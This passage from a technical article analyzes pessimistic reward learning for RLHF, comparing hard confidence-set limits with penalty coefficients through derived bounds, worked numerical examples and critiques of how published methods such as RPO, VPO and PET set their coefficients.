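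0.61 (1 + exp(R))² (C² + 1) √(Q/N) + KL/√N,

where KL is the divergence of π from the reference policy. This theorem does not assume a convex class either. A duality gap can change which reward the penalty selects, but the proof never compares the penalty with the hard limit.

### Where the square comes from

The calculation below uses Liu and colleagues' published proof, with one constant corrected, and leaves out the KL term. Neither paper makes the comparison explicitly.

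The first step resembles the proof for the hard limit. The true reward r₀ is one of the candidates in the penalized search, and training maximized the penalized worst case. It follows that the shortfall is at most the largest value, over all rewards r, of

G(π, r₀) − G(π, r) + (L(r₀) − L(r))/(ηN).

By the definition of C, the difference in relative value is at most CΔ. The likelihood bounds the other term. With probability 1 − δ, every reward in the class satisfies

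(L(r₀) − L(r))/N ≤ −k²Δ² + 3Q/N.

In words, a reward with a large error on the comparisons fits them worse than r₀ does, apart from an allowance for noise. Putting the two together, the shortfall is at most the largest value of CΔ − k²Δ²/η over all Δ, plus 3Q/(ηN). The parabola peaks at Δ = Cη/(2k²), so

shortfall ≤ ηC²/(4k²) + 3Q/(ηN).

The first term reflects the harm from too much pessimism. A large η lets the adversary move far from the data to lower the policy's value, and this effect is worse for a poorly covered policy. A small η keeps training close to the best fit, including its noise, and the second term reflects the harm from this lack of pessimism.

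The two terms are equal, and their sum is smallest, at η = (k/C)√(12Q/N). The bound is then 2C × 0.87√(Q/N)/k. Someone who does not know C can drop it from the formula and use η = k√(12Q/N). The first term is then proportional to C² and the second to 1, which gives (C² + 1) × 0.87√(Q/N)/k. The price of not knowing C is the ratio of the two bounds,

(C² + 1)/(2C) = (C + 1/C)/2,

which is about 5 at C = 10. Since the bounds shrink as 1/√N, making up a factor of 5 takes about 25 times as many comparisons.

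The same likelihood inequality gives a bound for the hard limit. Setting r = r̂ shows that the confidence set of radius 3Q contains r₀. Every reward in that set has k²Δ² ≤ 6Q/N, so the shortfall is at most C√(6Q/N)/k. The table gives all three bounds as multiples of √(Q/N)/k. Its second column assumes, as in the example above, that only one compared pair is relevant.

| C | Share of comparisons on the relevant pair | Hard limit | Penalty, η set with C | Penalty, η set without C |
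|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 4% | 12.2 | 8.7 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 24.5 | 17.3 | 87.5 |

For well-covered policies, the penalty has the better bound even when C is unknown. The hard limit has the better bound once C exceeds about 2.4. These are upper bounds, so the small differences near the top of the table reflect the proofs more than the methods.

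The corrected constant is the 4 in the first term, where Liu and colleagues have 8. In their proof, they take the squared Hellinger distance between two sets of choice probabilities to be at least the squared total variation distance, but in general it is only at least half of that. For two coins that land heads 60% and 40% of the time, the squared distances are 0.020 and 0.040, respectively. With the correction, the η in their theorem gives 2C² + 1 instead of C² + 1. The form of the bound doesn't change, and once η is rebalanced, neither does the amount by which the bound worsens when C is unknown.

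Dropping C from the formula amounts to guessing that it is 1. If a guess is wrong by a factor f in either direction, the bound is multiplied by (f + 1/f)/2, so a guess that is off by a factor of 2 raises the bound by only 25%. C is hard to guess because it depends on the true reward and on the policy one hopes to match, which is usually the unknown best one. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues show that a quantity computed from the features bounds C for any given policy, but one still has to specify the policy.

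### The square is not only an artifact of the proof

The same behavior follows directly from the formulas for linear rewards. A policy's standard error s is roughly proportional to its coverage coefficient C, so the matching multiplier λ* = s/√(2ζ) is proportional to C, and the matching η is proportional to 1/C. The effective radius of a fixed λ is s²/(2λ²), which grows with C². If a fixed λ gives a policy with C = 1 the chi-square radius of 9.15, it gives a policy with C = 10 an effective radius of 915.

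A coefficient that is too small for a policy can cause it to be wrongly rejected, as with policy C earlier, and the policy can lose even to the baseline. If the two standard errors are 0.02 and 0.2 and the second policy has a fitted relative value of 3, that policy scores 2.14 under the hard limit but −1.28 under the penalty, below the baseline's 0.

The approximation also yields a direct comparison of the guarantees. If r₀ lies within radius ζ, the shortfall under the hard limit is at most 2s√(2ζ), where s belongs to the policy one hopes to match. For a penalty whose λ suits a standard error f times smaller, it is at most

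s√(2ζ) × (1 + (f + 1/f)/2).

With the right coefficient, f = 1 and the penalty and the hard limit have equal bounds. At f = 10, the penalty's bound is about three times the hard limit's. This ratio is a fairer estimate of how much choosing the penalty over the hard limit increases the bound than the factor of 5, which compares two penalties.

### The range of the rewards

The penalty's coefficient depends on another unknown besides C, because the optimal η is also proportional to k, the smallest slope of σ. A larger reward range R calls for a smaller η, and so a larger λ, because comparisons with near-certain outcomes barely constrain the size of a score difference.

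Liu and colleagues use (1 + exp(R))⁻² for k, which is 0.072 at R = 1 and 0.000045 at R = 5, about 1,600 times smaller. The true smallest slope is exp(R) times this value, because their proof minimizes the two factors of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) separately, although they cannot both be small. The table shows what each constant implies for N = 10,000 and Q = 100, a round figure close to the value in the earlier example with ten weights. The last column uses the form of the published bound with C = 1 and no KL term.

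| R | Constant used for k | η | λ | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | published, 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.0028 | 1.7 |
| 1 | exact slope, 0.197 | 0.096 | 0.0010 | 0.62 |
| 5 | published, 0.000045 | 0.000022 | 4.6 | 2,734 |
| 5 | exact slope, 0.0066 | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 18 |

No policy can fall short by more than R, so only the second row is informative. At R = 5, the bound drops below 5 only after about 3 billion comparisons with the published constant, or about 136,000 with the exact slope. The theorem is useful for showing how the bound scales, but much less useful for choosing η. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues choose η by validation loss.

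The published η is also less cautious than it looks. With the exact slope in the formula, it is the best choice for C = exp(R), which is 148 at R = 5. Copying η from the end of the proof instead of the theorem causes the opposite error, because the expression there omits the factor (1 + exp(R))⁻², which makes η about 22,000 times larger at R = 5.

The hard limit's guarantee also contains 1/k, so a wide reward range weakens both theorems, although the radius depends on the range only logarithmically. A wrong guess about k doesn't affect the hard limit's algorithm, but it changes the penalty version's pessimism in direct proportion.

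When a long response accumulates reward over many steps, R can grow with the number of steps, and 1/k then grows exponentially. Zhan and colleagues suggest having people compare single steps instead, judging each by how much reward it would lose relative to the best continuation. These losses can stay small even when total rewards are large.

### An earlier case of the same trade

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) analyzes both versions in a setting where an agent learns from a log of past decisions with observed rewards. The adversary chooses a value function, which predicts the total future reward of a policy from each state. The function's Bellman error measures how poorly it fits the data by comparing its prediction at one step with the observed reward plus its prediction for the next step. The constrained version takes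 the lowest predicted value among functions whose error is at most ε. The regularized version minimizes the predicted value plus λ times the error.

| Version | Rate for n logged decisions | Extra data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Regularized, linear class | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Regularized, general class | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |

Xie and colleagues set λ without knowing the coverage, and the following error bounds explain their slower rate. Let V be the largest possible value, and suppose the true value function has error at most ε, which is of order 1/n. The selected function's total, its value plus λ times its error, cannot exceed that of the true function, so its error is at most V/λ + ε. Its predictions are then off by roughly the square root of V/λ, while the penalty on the true function adds up to λε. Balancing these two terms gives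 λ proportional to ε^(−2/3) and a bound proportional to ε^(1/3), which is of order n^(−1/3).

The further drop to n^(−1/5) comes mostly from the way the regularized algorithm improves its policy over many rounds, rather than from the penalty. The Bellman error depends on the policy, so the analysis has to cover every policy that the rounds could produce. More rounds reduce the optimization error but enlarge that set of policies. This problem does not arise in preference learning, because the loss there does not depend on the policy.

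Both of their bounds are linear in the counterpart of C, so for the regularized version, the effect of not knowing the coverage is a slower rate. Liu and colleagues keep the N^(−1/2) rate, but their bound scales with C². They get the faster rate by bounding the adversary's benefit by CΔ, whereas the argument above bounds it only by the full range V.

A similar choice exists for preferences. In the bound ηC²/(4k²) + 3Q/(ηN), setting η proportional to N^(−2/3) makes the C² term shrink as N^(−2/3), but the term without C shrinks only as N^(−1/3). This suits someone who fears very poor coverage and has a moderate amount of data. With enough data, setting η proportional to N^(−1/2) gives a smaller bound for any fixed C.

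## Keeping one coefficient while the policy and the data change

A coefficient that matches a radius at one point in training usually stops matching it later. The effective radius of a fixed λ is s²/(2λ²), where s is the policy's standard error, so the radius grows as training moves the policy away from the baseline and s increases. As people supply more comparisons, the effective radius shrinks under a fixed λ and grows under a fixed η. This drift does not always change the final policy, and an engineer can measure it by fitting the reward model one extra time.

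### A policy that leaves the range of the data

Suppose one feature measures how detailed a response is, and the reward is w for each unit of detail. People compare 10,000 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response is more detailed by 0.025 units. They prefer the more detailed response 5,125 times. The fitted weight is 2.0, with a standard error of 0.8.

Training can raise the average detail of the responses by up to one unit, which is forty times the difference that people judged. When the average has moved t units from the baseline, the relative value is wt and its standard error is 0.8t. The table shows how the effective radius changes with t for three fixed coefficients when the intended radius is 2.

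| Move t | s | λ that gives radius 2 | Radius at λ = 0.4 | Radius at λ = 0.2 | Radius at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 128 |

A coefficient of 0.4 suits the end of the run but provides almost no pessimism at the start, while 0.05 suits the start but is far too pessimistic at the end. A compromise of 0.2 is not pessimistic enough at the start and too pessimistic at the end. It lowers w by half a standard error in the first row and by four standard errors in the last, whereas the hard limit lowers w by two in every row.

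At the baseline, s is 0, so any fixed coefficient gives the best-fitting reward and the first steps match ordinary RLHF, at least in directions that the comparisons cover.

### Where the run ends

The policy keeps adding detail as long as the worst-case weight is positive. Under the hard limit, that weight is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 at every t, so the policy moves the full unit. Under the penalty, the weight is 2 − 0.64t/λ. With λ = 0.4, it falls from 2 to 0.4 during the run and never reaches zero, so the policy again moves the full unit, and the mismatch affects only the path in this example.

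The weight reaches zero at t = 0.625 with λ = 0.2 and at t = 0.156 with λ = 0.05, and training stops there. In both cases the effective radius is then 3.1, which is the excess loss of a reward that ignores detail altogether. The radii of 8 and 128 in the last row would therefore occur only if the run started far from the baseline, for instance from a policy already trained with ordinary RLHF. A coefficient that is too small tends to make the policy stall, and only rarely produces a very large effective radius.

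The opposite error occurs when the evidence is weaker. If the more detailed response had won 5,075 times, the fitted weight would be 1.2. The hard limit would lower that weight to −0.4 and keep the policy at the baseline. A coefficient of 0.4 would let the policy move 0.75 units, even though that coefficient gives exactly the intended radius at t = 1.

If the reward class is convex and λ matches the radius at the saddle point, the path makes no difference to a run that converges, but engineers stop many runs before then. In the linear case, policies A and B have fitted values of 1.0 and 2.0 and standard errors of 0.1 and 0.8. Starting at the baseline, the best small move under any fixed coefficient puts all the moved probability on B, which has the higher fitted value. Under a hard limit of radius 2, the best small move puts 89% of it on A. A run that stops after a few steps therefore still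 favors B under a fixed coefficient and A under the hard limit.

In a non-convex class, a temporary error can become permanent. The network with one hidden unit is an example. It scores a response −max(0, wx), where x is the response's length minus the right length. The policy gives the short response c with probability p and the long response b otherwise. With λ = 0.04, the worst-case weight found from the best fit falls from 0.85 towards 0 as p rises to 0.8. If one large policy step takes p past 0.8, the weight turns negative. Both of the responses that people compared then score 0, so the loss has zero gradient and cannot raise the weight again. The weight keeps falling until the policy has returned to b, where the run ends. With λ = 0.104, the weight would have settled at 0.42 and the policy would always have answered c. In a convex class, the loss would have raised the weight again as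 soon as p dropped.

Training can also circle the solution. If the code alternates one gradient step for the reward with one for the policy, each reacts to the other's last move. Near a saddle point where neither is at a bound, the distance from it shrinks in each round by a factor of about

√(1 − hλH),

where h is the reward model's learning rate and H is the curvature of the loss. In the detail example H is 1.56. With learning rates of 0.01 for both players, halving the distance takes about 440 rounds at λ = 0.2 and about 1,800 at λ = 0.05. So a smaller coefficient also means less damping. In a direction that no comparison covers, H is 0 and the circling continues until the reward hits a bound or someone stops the run, and the final policy depends on when that happens.

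Xu and colleagues call this instability the main challenge of adversarial training. To avoid training a policy during the adversarial stage, their method PET samples 64 responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest current reward. They then freeze the pessimistic reward and train a policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

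Freezing the reward stops the effective radius from growing, but the reward remains a worst case for the best-of-64 policy rather than for the PPO policy. Picking the best of 64 samples multiplies no response's probability by more than 64, so the best-of-64 policy's KL divergence from the model it samples is at most ln 64 ≈ 4.2. The PPO policy ended at a divergence of 114 from the reference policy, and another reward with the same excess loss may well rate it lower. Still, the PPO policy won 40.8% of comparisons against human-written summaries, compared with 39.2% for best-of-64 on the same kind of reward, so the experiment provides no evidence that the mismatch did harm.

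### Four times as many comparisons

The dataset also changes. In the earlier example, a beat b in 70 of 100 comparisons, and a radius of 2 matched λ = 0.104 and η = 0.096. Suppose people make 300 more comparisons, and a has 280 wins out of 400. The best-fitting lead is still 0.847, but the evidence for it is stronger.

| Setting kept from before | Worst-case lead | Effective radius | λ now | η now |
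|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 2 | 0.632 | 2 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| λ = 0.104 | 0.735 | 0.53 | 0.104 | 0.024 |
| η = 0.096 | 0.422 | 8 | 0.026 | 0.096 |

The fixed radius moves the worst case from 0.422 to 0.632, closer to the fit, as it should with better data. The fixed λ moves it too far, because moving the lead a given distance from the fit now lowers the log-likelihood four times as much, while the weight on log-likelihood has not changed. The fixed η leaves the worst case where it was, because it is applied to the average loss, which is the same at every lead for 280 wins in 400 as for 70 in 100.

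For linear rewards, if new comparisons resemble the old ones, H grows in proportion to N and s falls as 1/√N. The matching coefficient λ* = s/√(2ζ) therefore falls as 1/√N, and so does the matching η = 1/(λ*N). If either setting is held fixed as N grows, its ratio to the matching value grows as √N.

| Setting kept | Amount subtracted from the fitted value | Effective radius |
|---|---|---|
| Radius ζ | falls as 1/√N | constant |
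| λ | falls as 1/N | falls as 1/N |
| η | constant | grows as N |

At 10,000 comparisons with 7,000 wins, the fixed η still gives a worst-case lead of 0.422, at an effective radius of 200, and more data would not raise it. The fixed λ gives 0.843, about a fifth of a standard error below the fit. For a single policy chosen in advance, the true value lies below a bound two standard errors below the fit about 2% of the time. It lies below the fixed-λ bound about 15% of the time at 400 comparisons and about 42% at 10,000.

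This hardly matters for a and b, since the fit is accurate for them by then. It does harm on responses that people have compared only a few times, which training keeps producing when it samples from a changing policy. If the fit overestimates a response by z standard errors, each of size s, the variance penalty leaves an overestimate of zs − s²/(2λ), which reaches its maximum of λz²/2 at s = zλ. With λ = 0.104 and z = 2, that maximum is 0.21, however large the rest of the dataset becomes. The penalty's guarantee has the same weakness. In terms of λ, it bounds the shortfall by C²/(4k²λN) + 3Qλ. As N grows, the second term does not vanish if λ is fixed, and the first does not vanish if η is fixed.

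An older line of work reached the same conclusion for optimism, where the reward term has the opposite sign. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and observes its reward. To encourage the learner to try uncertain options, the method adds α(t) times the predicted reward to the log-likelihood of the t observations so far. In the notation used here, λ = 1/α(t) and η = α(t)/t. The original 1982 version of the method requires α(t) to grow without limit and α(t)/t to shrink to zero, so neither λ nor η can stay fixed.

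The bound that Hung and colleagues prove on the total reward lost over T rounds shows why. Apart from logarithmic factors, it contains the sum of 1/(2α(t)) over those rounds and a separate term, α(T)/2. The sum grows in proportion to T if α is constant, and α(T)/2 does if α is proportional to t. They choose α(t) = √t, so both terms grow only as √T. This is only an analogy for the pessimistic case, because optimism and pessimism fail in different ways, but the rate matches the one derived above.

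A single constant can be adequate if the designer knows the final amount of data. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, whose online method is also optimistic, sets one α from the planned number of rounds T, roughly in proportion to √T. If s² falls as 1/t, the effective radius after 1% of the rounds is a hundred times its final value. An optimistic learner would therefore explore more at the start, while a pessimistic one would hardly leave the baseline until late in the run.

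Chen and colleagues describe a refinement that allows a different α in each round and uses the current policy as the calibration policy, which serves as the baseline. Because the baseline moves with the policy, s measures only the uncertainty of the latest change. The same λ then gives a much smaller effective radius than it would against the original baseline.

Methods built on a hard limit have less to adjust. The algorithm in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) keeps one radius on a summed squared error while its dataset grows, so the allowance per comparison shrinks without another rule. However, a constant radius is not always right. The explicit radius of Lee and colleagues grows with the logarithm of N, by about 14 for ten weights when N quadruples. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses a separate radius for each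 episode, which depends on the weights that the method currently gives to its accumulated data.

### New comparisons that do not resemble the old

The 1/√N rule fails when people collect new comparisons mainly for responses that have few. Suppose response a has won 7 of its 10 comparisons in a dataset of 10,000, and people add 90 more with the same win rate. N rises by less than 1%, so a schedule based on N alone would barely change λ. But the standard error of a's lead falls from 0.69 to 0.22, and the matching λ falls by a factor of about three.

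*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) collects data in this targeted way. It searches for responses that a reward model overrates, adds about 1,000 pairs in which such a response loses to an ordinary one, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, its attack no longer succeeds. The method chooses the winner of each added pair by rule, but anyone who later applies a radius to the enlarged dataset would be treating these labels as 1,000 independent human judgments. A reward that scores the two responses equally in all 1,000 pairs loses up to 1,000 ln 2 ≈ 693 of log-likelihood, so a radius of 2 or even 100 excludes it.

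The scale of the rewards can also change during training. Many training loops divide rewards by a running standard deviation τ before the policy update. If the value term uses the scaled reward and the loss uses the original one, the search minimizes G/τ + λe, which has the same solution as minimizing G + λτe. When τ doubles, the effective coefficient doubles and the effective radius falls to a quarter.

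A change of annotators can have a similar effect without any rescaling in the code. If the number of people who prefer a rises from 70 to 90 out of 100, the fitted lead rises from 0.85 to 2.20. The loss is flatter at the larger lead, so the coefficient of 0.104 that gave a radius of 2 now gives a radius of 3.4.

### Prompt groups that share a coefficient

One coefficient usually applies to every kind of prompt, although people may have compared many answers to cooking questions and few to legal ones. Suppose each kind makes up half the prompts, the standard errors are 0.1 for cooking and 0.8 for law, and the errors are independent. The standard error of the overall value is then 0.40, and a total radius of 2 corresponds to λ = 0.20. At that coefficient, cooking accounts for 0.03 of the excess loss and law for 1.97. The search lowers the value of the cooking answers by 0.025, or a quarter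 of a standard error, and the value of the legal answers by 1.59, or about two standard errors.

A hard limit on the total excess loss divides it among the groups in exactly the same way, so this is not a defect of the penalty. But a designer who wants each group to have its own radius of 2 needs λ = 0.025 for cooking and 0.2 for law, which a single shared coefficient cannot provide. The problem is worst for rare prompts. If a group with a standard error of 0.8 makes up only 1% of the prompts, λ = 0.20 lowers the value of its answers by just 0.03, because an error there barely affects the average.

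The two methods differ once the policy changes. If training doubles the standard error on legal questions, a total radius of 2 leaves less excess loss for cooking, so the deduction there falls by half. With a fixed λ, the deduction for cooking answers does not change. Anyone who needs protection for every prompt has to require it explicitly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives one version that does this, by subtracting enough from each response's score to keep it at or below the true reward. Another version in the paper penalizes the policy's uncertainty as a whole.

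### Measuring the radius that a run has used

All these kinds of drift affect the effective radius, which the engineer can measure during a run. The engineer first fits r̂ to the comparisons with no value term and records its total loss L(r̂). At each checkpoint, the engineer computes the total loss, on the same comparisons, of the reward selected by the penalized search and subtracts L(r̂). The difference is the excess loss. If the code averages the loss, the engineer multiplies the difference by N before comparing it with the intended radius.

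For a fixed policy, the effective radius is roughly proportional to 1/λ², so multiplying λ by √(measured radius/intended radius) approximately corrects it. In the example with 400 comparisons, this gives 0.104 × √(0.53/2) = 0.054, while the exact value is 0.053. An algorithm can repeat the correction throughout training.

The calculation needs the whole dataset. With 10,000 comparisons, a radius of 2 is a difference of 0.0002 in average loss. If the engineer estimates the radius from a batch of 64, using the same batch for both rewards, the scaled-up estimate has a standard error of about √(10,000/64) × √(2 × 2) = 25. If the dataset has grown since the last fit, r̂ also needs refitting, because the old r̂ no longer minimizes the loss and subtracting its loss would understate the radius.

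Imperfect optimization can make the measured excess loss misleading in two ways. If the fit of r̂ stopped before reaching the minimum, L(r̂) is too high and the excess loss is too low, sometimes below zero. A negative value proves that r̂ was not the best fit. If the search for the worst-case reward stopped too early, the excess loss is correct for the reward it found, but a worse reward may exist at the same radius. Restarting the search from several points with the policy held fixed gives some idea of how much worse that reward could be.

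Repeated passes over the data are harder to handle. Suppose the 100 comparisons between a and b had involved 100 different prompts. A large network could then memorize every choice and bring the loss close to 0, while a reward that predicts 70% each time has a loss of 61. If r̂ is the memorizing network, this sensible reward has an excess loss of 61, and a radius of 2 excludes it. So the measured radius depends on how long r̂ trained.

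The pessimistic reward's loss also depends on how long it trained. A method such as PET starts from r̂ and keeps training on the same comparisons, so further memorization can lower the loss while the value term raises it. A fair baseline is a copy of r̂ trained for the same number of additional steps without the value term.

The excess loss can also be modest when the value has changed a lot, because lowering the score of a response that nobody compared does not affect the loss. The stalled runs in the detail example would have an unremarkable excess loss of 3.1. Logging G for the selected reward reveals both cases. A large fall in G with little excess loss suggests missing coverage, and a G near zero when the policy has stopped moving suggests that the coefficient is too small. Computing the excess loss separately for each prompt group shows which groups it comes from.

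The intended radius is often the least certain number in the comparison, because the rules for setting it fail for large networks, whose scores may be unbounded, as *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out. For such a network, the measurement can show that one run was four times as pessimistic as another, or that pessimism grew tenfold between two checkpoints, but not which of those levels the data justify.

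## How published methods set the coefficient

Researchers who test pessimistic reward learning on language models usually derive a formula for the amount of pessimism, then run their experiments with a value chosen another way. None of the papers below reports the excess loss of the reward its method selected, so the radius that each coefficient corresponds to is unknown.

The table covers the penalized methods already introduced and a newer one from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) that starts from a radius instead of a coefficient.

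| Source | Setting in the theory | Setting in the offline language-model tests | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | coefficient left free | no experiments | none |
| Liu and colleagues | η proportional to 1/√N | η = 0.005 for two datasets | held-out data |
| Mei and colleagues | α = √N | α = 1 | preliminary trials |
| Xu and colleagues | weight on the loss proportional to √N | weight of 10 | the setup of the original DPO paper |
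| Ahmed and colleagues | radius from comparison counts | weight of 1 or 3 | not explained |

### A penalty without a rule

Zhan and colleagues give a procedure for solving the penalized problem in an appendix. Each round samples one response from the policy, one from the baseline and one comparison from the dataset. The reward model is updated to lower the policy response's score relative to the baseline response's while still fitting the comparison. The policy is then updated with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes high-scoring responses more probable. The procedure does not specify the coefficient, the number of reward updates per policy update or when to stop.

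The printed formulas contain another slip besides the missing factor of N described earlier. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of each choice, but the appendix uses the gradient of the probability itself. This multiplies each update by the choice's probability, so the policy would hardly learn from rare responses.

Zhan and colleagues cite RAMBO, a 2022 algorithm by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, as evidence that such a penalty works. RAMBO also replaces a hard constraint with a penalty, and it performed well on D4RL, a standard collection of logged data for reinforcement learning. But its adversary chooses a model of the environment, and the agent observes its rewards directly, so the multiplier weighs value against the fit to observed state changes rather than to human choices. RAMBO's success is a reason to try a penalty in preference learning, but a multiplier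 tuned on D4RL has no meaningful counterpart there.

### One coefficient for two datasets

Liu and colleagues call their practical method regularized preference optimization (RPO). It has no separate reward model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy π for a reward r satisfies

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + a constant for the prompt,

where π_ref is the reference policy. Substituting this into the relative value of π, minus its KL penalty, cancels the constant and leaves

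−β × the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the baseline's responses.

Lowering the policy's value therefore means making the baseline's responses more probable. RPO uses the preferred responses in the data as the baseline, so it adds an imitation loss, the negative log-probability of those responses, to the DPO loss. In the derivation, the imitation loss has a weight of ηβ.

Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with about seven billion parameters each and chose η = 0.005 for both. The "beta" series used roughly 60,000 comparisons and the "gemma" series roughly 7,000. With λ = 1/(ηN), this gives λ = 0.0033 for the larger dataset and 0.029 for the smaller, a ratio of 8.6. Their theorem makes λ proportional to 1/√N, which would give a ratio of 2.9 if nothing else differed. If 0.005 suits the larger dataset, the theorem's scaling would put η for the smaller one at about 0.015.

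These conversions assume that the code multiplies the imitation loss by ηβ. The paper says only that the implementation adds an imitation loss to the DPO loss, so 0.005 may be the whole weight, in which case η is 0.005/β. The appendix's table of remaining settings lists "eta" as 0.01 and 0.05. This is probably "beta" with the "b" missing, because the text already gives a different value for η and the table has no other entry for β. Reading it as β gives the following implied coefficients.

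| Weight on the imitation loss | Comparisons | η | λ | Standard error at which the radius is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 × β | 60,000 | 0.005 | 0.0033 | 0.0067 |
| 0.005 × β | 7,000 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| 0.005 | 60,000 | 0.5 | 0.000033 | 0.000067 |
| 0.005 | 7,000 | 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 |

The last column uses the quadratic approximation, in which a coefficient λ gives a radius of 2 to a policy with standard error 2λ. If all 60,000 comparisons were between the same two evenly matched responses, the standard error of the lead would still be 0.008. Even in the first row, a policy that switched from one response to the other would then have an effective radius of about 3. A real dataset spreads its comparisons far more thinly. In the third row, the formula gives a radius of about 30,000 for the same switch. The approximation is too inaccurate to use at that distance, but the coefficient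 would clearly place almost no limit on the adversary.

The uncertainty about the weight also leaves it unclear how much RPO relies on imitation in practice. For each comparison, the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response with weight βσ(−m), where m is the policy's current margin in favor of that response. The imitation loss adds ηβ to this weight. At the start of training, m is 0 and σ(−m) is 1/2, so with η = 0.005 the imitation loss contributes 1% as much as the DPO loss. The contributions become equal only when the policy already gives the preferred response a 99.5% chance of winning. With η = 0.5, they are equal at the first step.

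Two details suggest, but don't establish, that 0.005 is the whole weight. Liu and colleagues report that preferred responses kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO, which would be surprising for a 1% contribution. In a later experiment on mathematics, reasoning and coding, they also set "the coefficient for the SFT loss regularizer" to 0.2, which sounds like a direct weight (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is their name for imitation).

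The later experiment's weight can't be converted to λ in any case, because its imitation loss divides each response's log-probability by the response's length in tokens. A weight of 0.2 on this average equals a weight of 0.001 on the total for a 200-token response and 0.01 for a 20-token one. With this division, the imitation term no longer equals the relative value of any policy, so the link to a worst-case reward is only approximate.

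### What held-out loss can select

Liu and colleagues chose η by validation loss on part of the test split, which they did not use again. This is a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but a weak guide to the right amount of pessimism, because pessimism matters most for responses unlike those that people compared. In the first example, with responses a, b and c, held-out comparisons between a and b cannot show whether the reward for c is too high.

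The paper also does not specify which loss it compared. If it was RPO's full objective, a larger η adds a larger imitation term and raises the total even when the model is no worse. If it was the DPO loss alone, the comparison selects the η whose model best predicts held-out choices, which might be near zero even when the policy needs strong protection elsewhere.

### What the RPO results can show

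In the first evaluation, GPT-4 compared answers to 200 prompts from the test split. Liu and colleagues kept 150 judgments after discarding unusable ones. RPO beat DPO by 56% to 44% in the beta series and by 54% to 46% in the gemma series. With 150 judgments, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. Pooling the two gives RPO a 55% win rate, with a standard error of about 3 points.

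Liu and colleagues also ran two public benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 160 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers to 805 questions beat those of a GPT-4 model, with an adjustment for length. The table includes the officially released DPO models, whose training setup Liu and colleagues followed.

| Test | RPO | DPO, trained by Liu and colleagues | DPO, official release |
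|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, beta | 7.381 | 7.278 | 7.200 |
| MT-Bench, gemma | 7.916 | 7.688 | 7.719 |
| AlpacaEval, beta | 23.28% | 21.15% | 13.20% |
| AlpacaEval, gemma | 15.51% | 15.36% | 14.78% |

RPO comes first in every row, which is some evidence that the imitation loss helps. But on AlpacaEval the two DPO models differ by 8.0 points in the beta series and 0.6 in the gemma series, while RPO's gains over DPO are 2.1 and 0.2. Training details unrelated to pessimism therefore seem to matter more than the imitation loss. Only RPO's gain of 0.23 on MT-Bench in the gemma series is well above the difference between the two DPO models.

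DPO is RPO with η = 0, so the experiments compare only one positive value of the coefficient with zero. Even a large gain wouldn't show whether 0.001 or 0.05 would have done better, or whether the two datasets need different values.

Xu and colleagues unintentionally tested how well RPO's coefficient transfers when they ran its published code on a one-billion-parameter model for summarizing Reddit posts, keeping the hyperparameters from the RPO paper. Across two random seeds, a judge model preferred RPO's summaries to human ones 33.6% of the time on average, against 37.5% for DPO. On a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, RPO averaged 93.1 and DPO 95.0. The imitation term, which had helped slightly in the original setting, therefore slightly hurt performance in both new ones. A badly matched coefficient could explain this, since the model, the data and the number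 of comparisons had all changed. So could the quality of the preferred responses that RPO imitates. Runs with two or three other values of η would have helped separate these explanations.

### A sum or an average

Mei and colleagues tested their method, VPO, on multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. For each training question they made three comparisons, pairing the correct answer with each wrong one. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 10 and reported results for α = 1. Their theorem uses α = √N.

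Setting α = 1 can be too low or too high, depending on whether the code sums the loss over the dataset, as the equations do, or averages it, as training code usually does. With 2,500 comparisons, for example, the theorem gives α = 50 and λ = 1/50. If the code sums the loss, α = 1 means λ = 1, which is 50 times less pessimistic than the theorem, and none of the values tried reached 50. If the code averages the loss, α = 1 means λ = 1/2,500, which is 50 times more pessimistic than the theorem. In both cases the setting differs from the theorem by a factor of √N, so the ambiguity grows with the dataset.

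The online experiments suggest an average. There the method is optimistic, and Mei and colleagues used a coefficient of

α/√(1 + number of training steps).

The VPO paper calls this decrease exponential, but it is much slower, reducing the coefficient by a factor of about 71 over 5,000 steps. In the theory of reward-biased estimation, on which VPO is based, the coefficient for a summed loss grows as the square root of the amount of data. Averaging the loss divides the coefficient by the amount of data, so it shrinks as one over the square root of that amount. The schedule therefore matches the theory only if the loss is an average.

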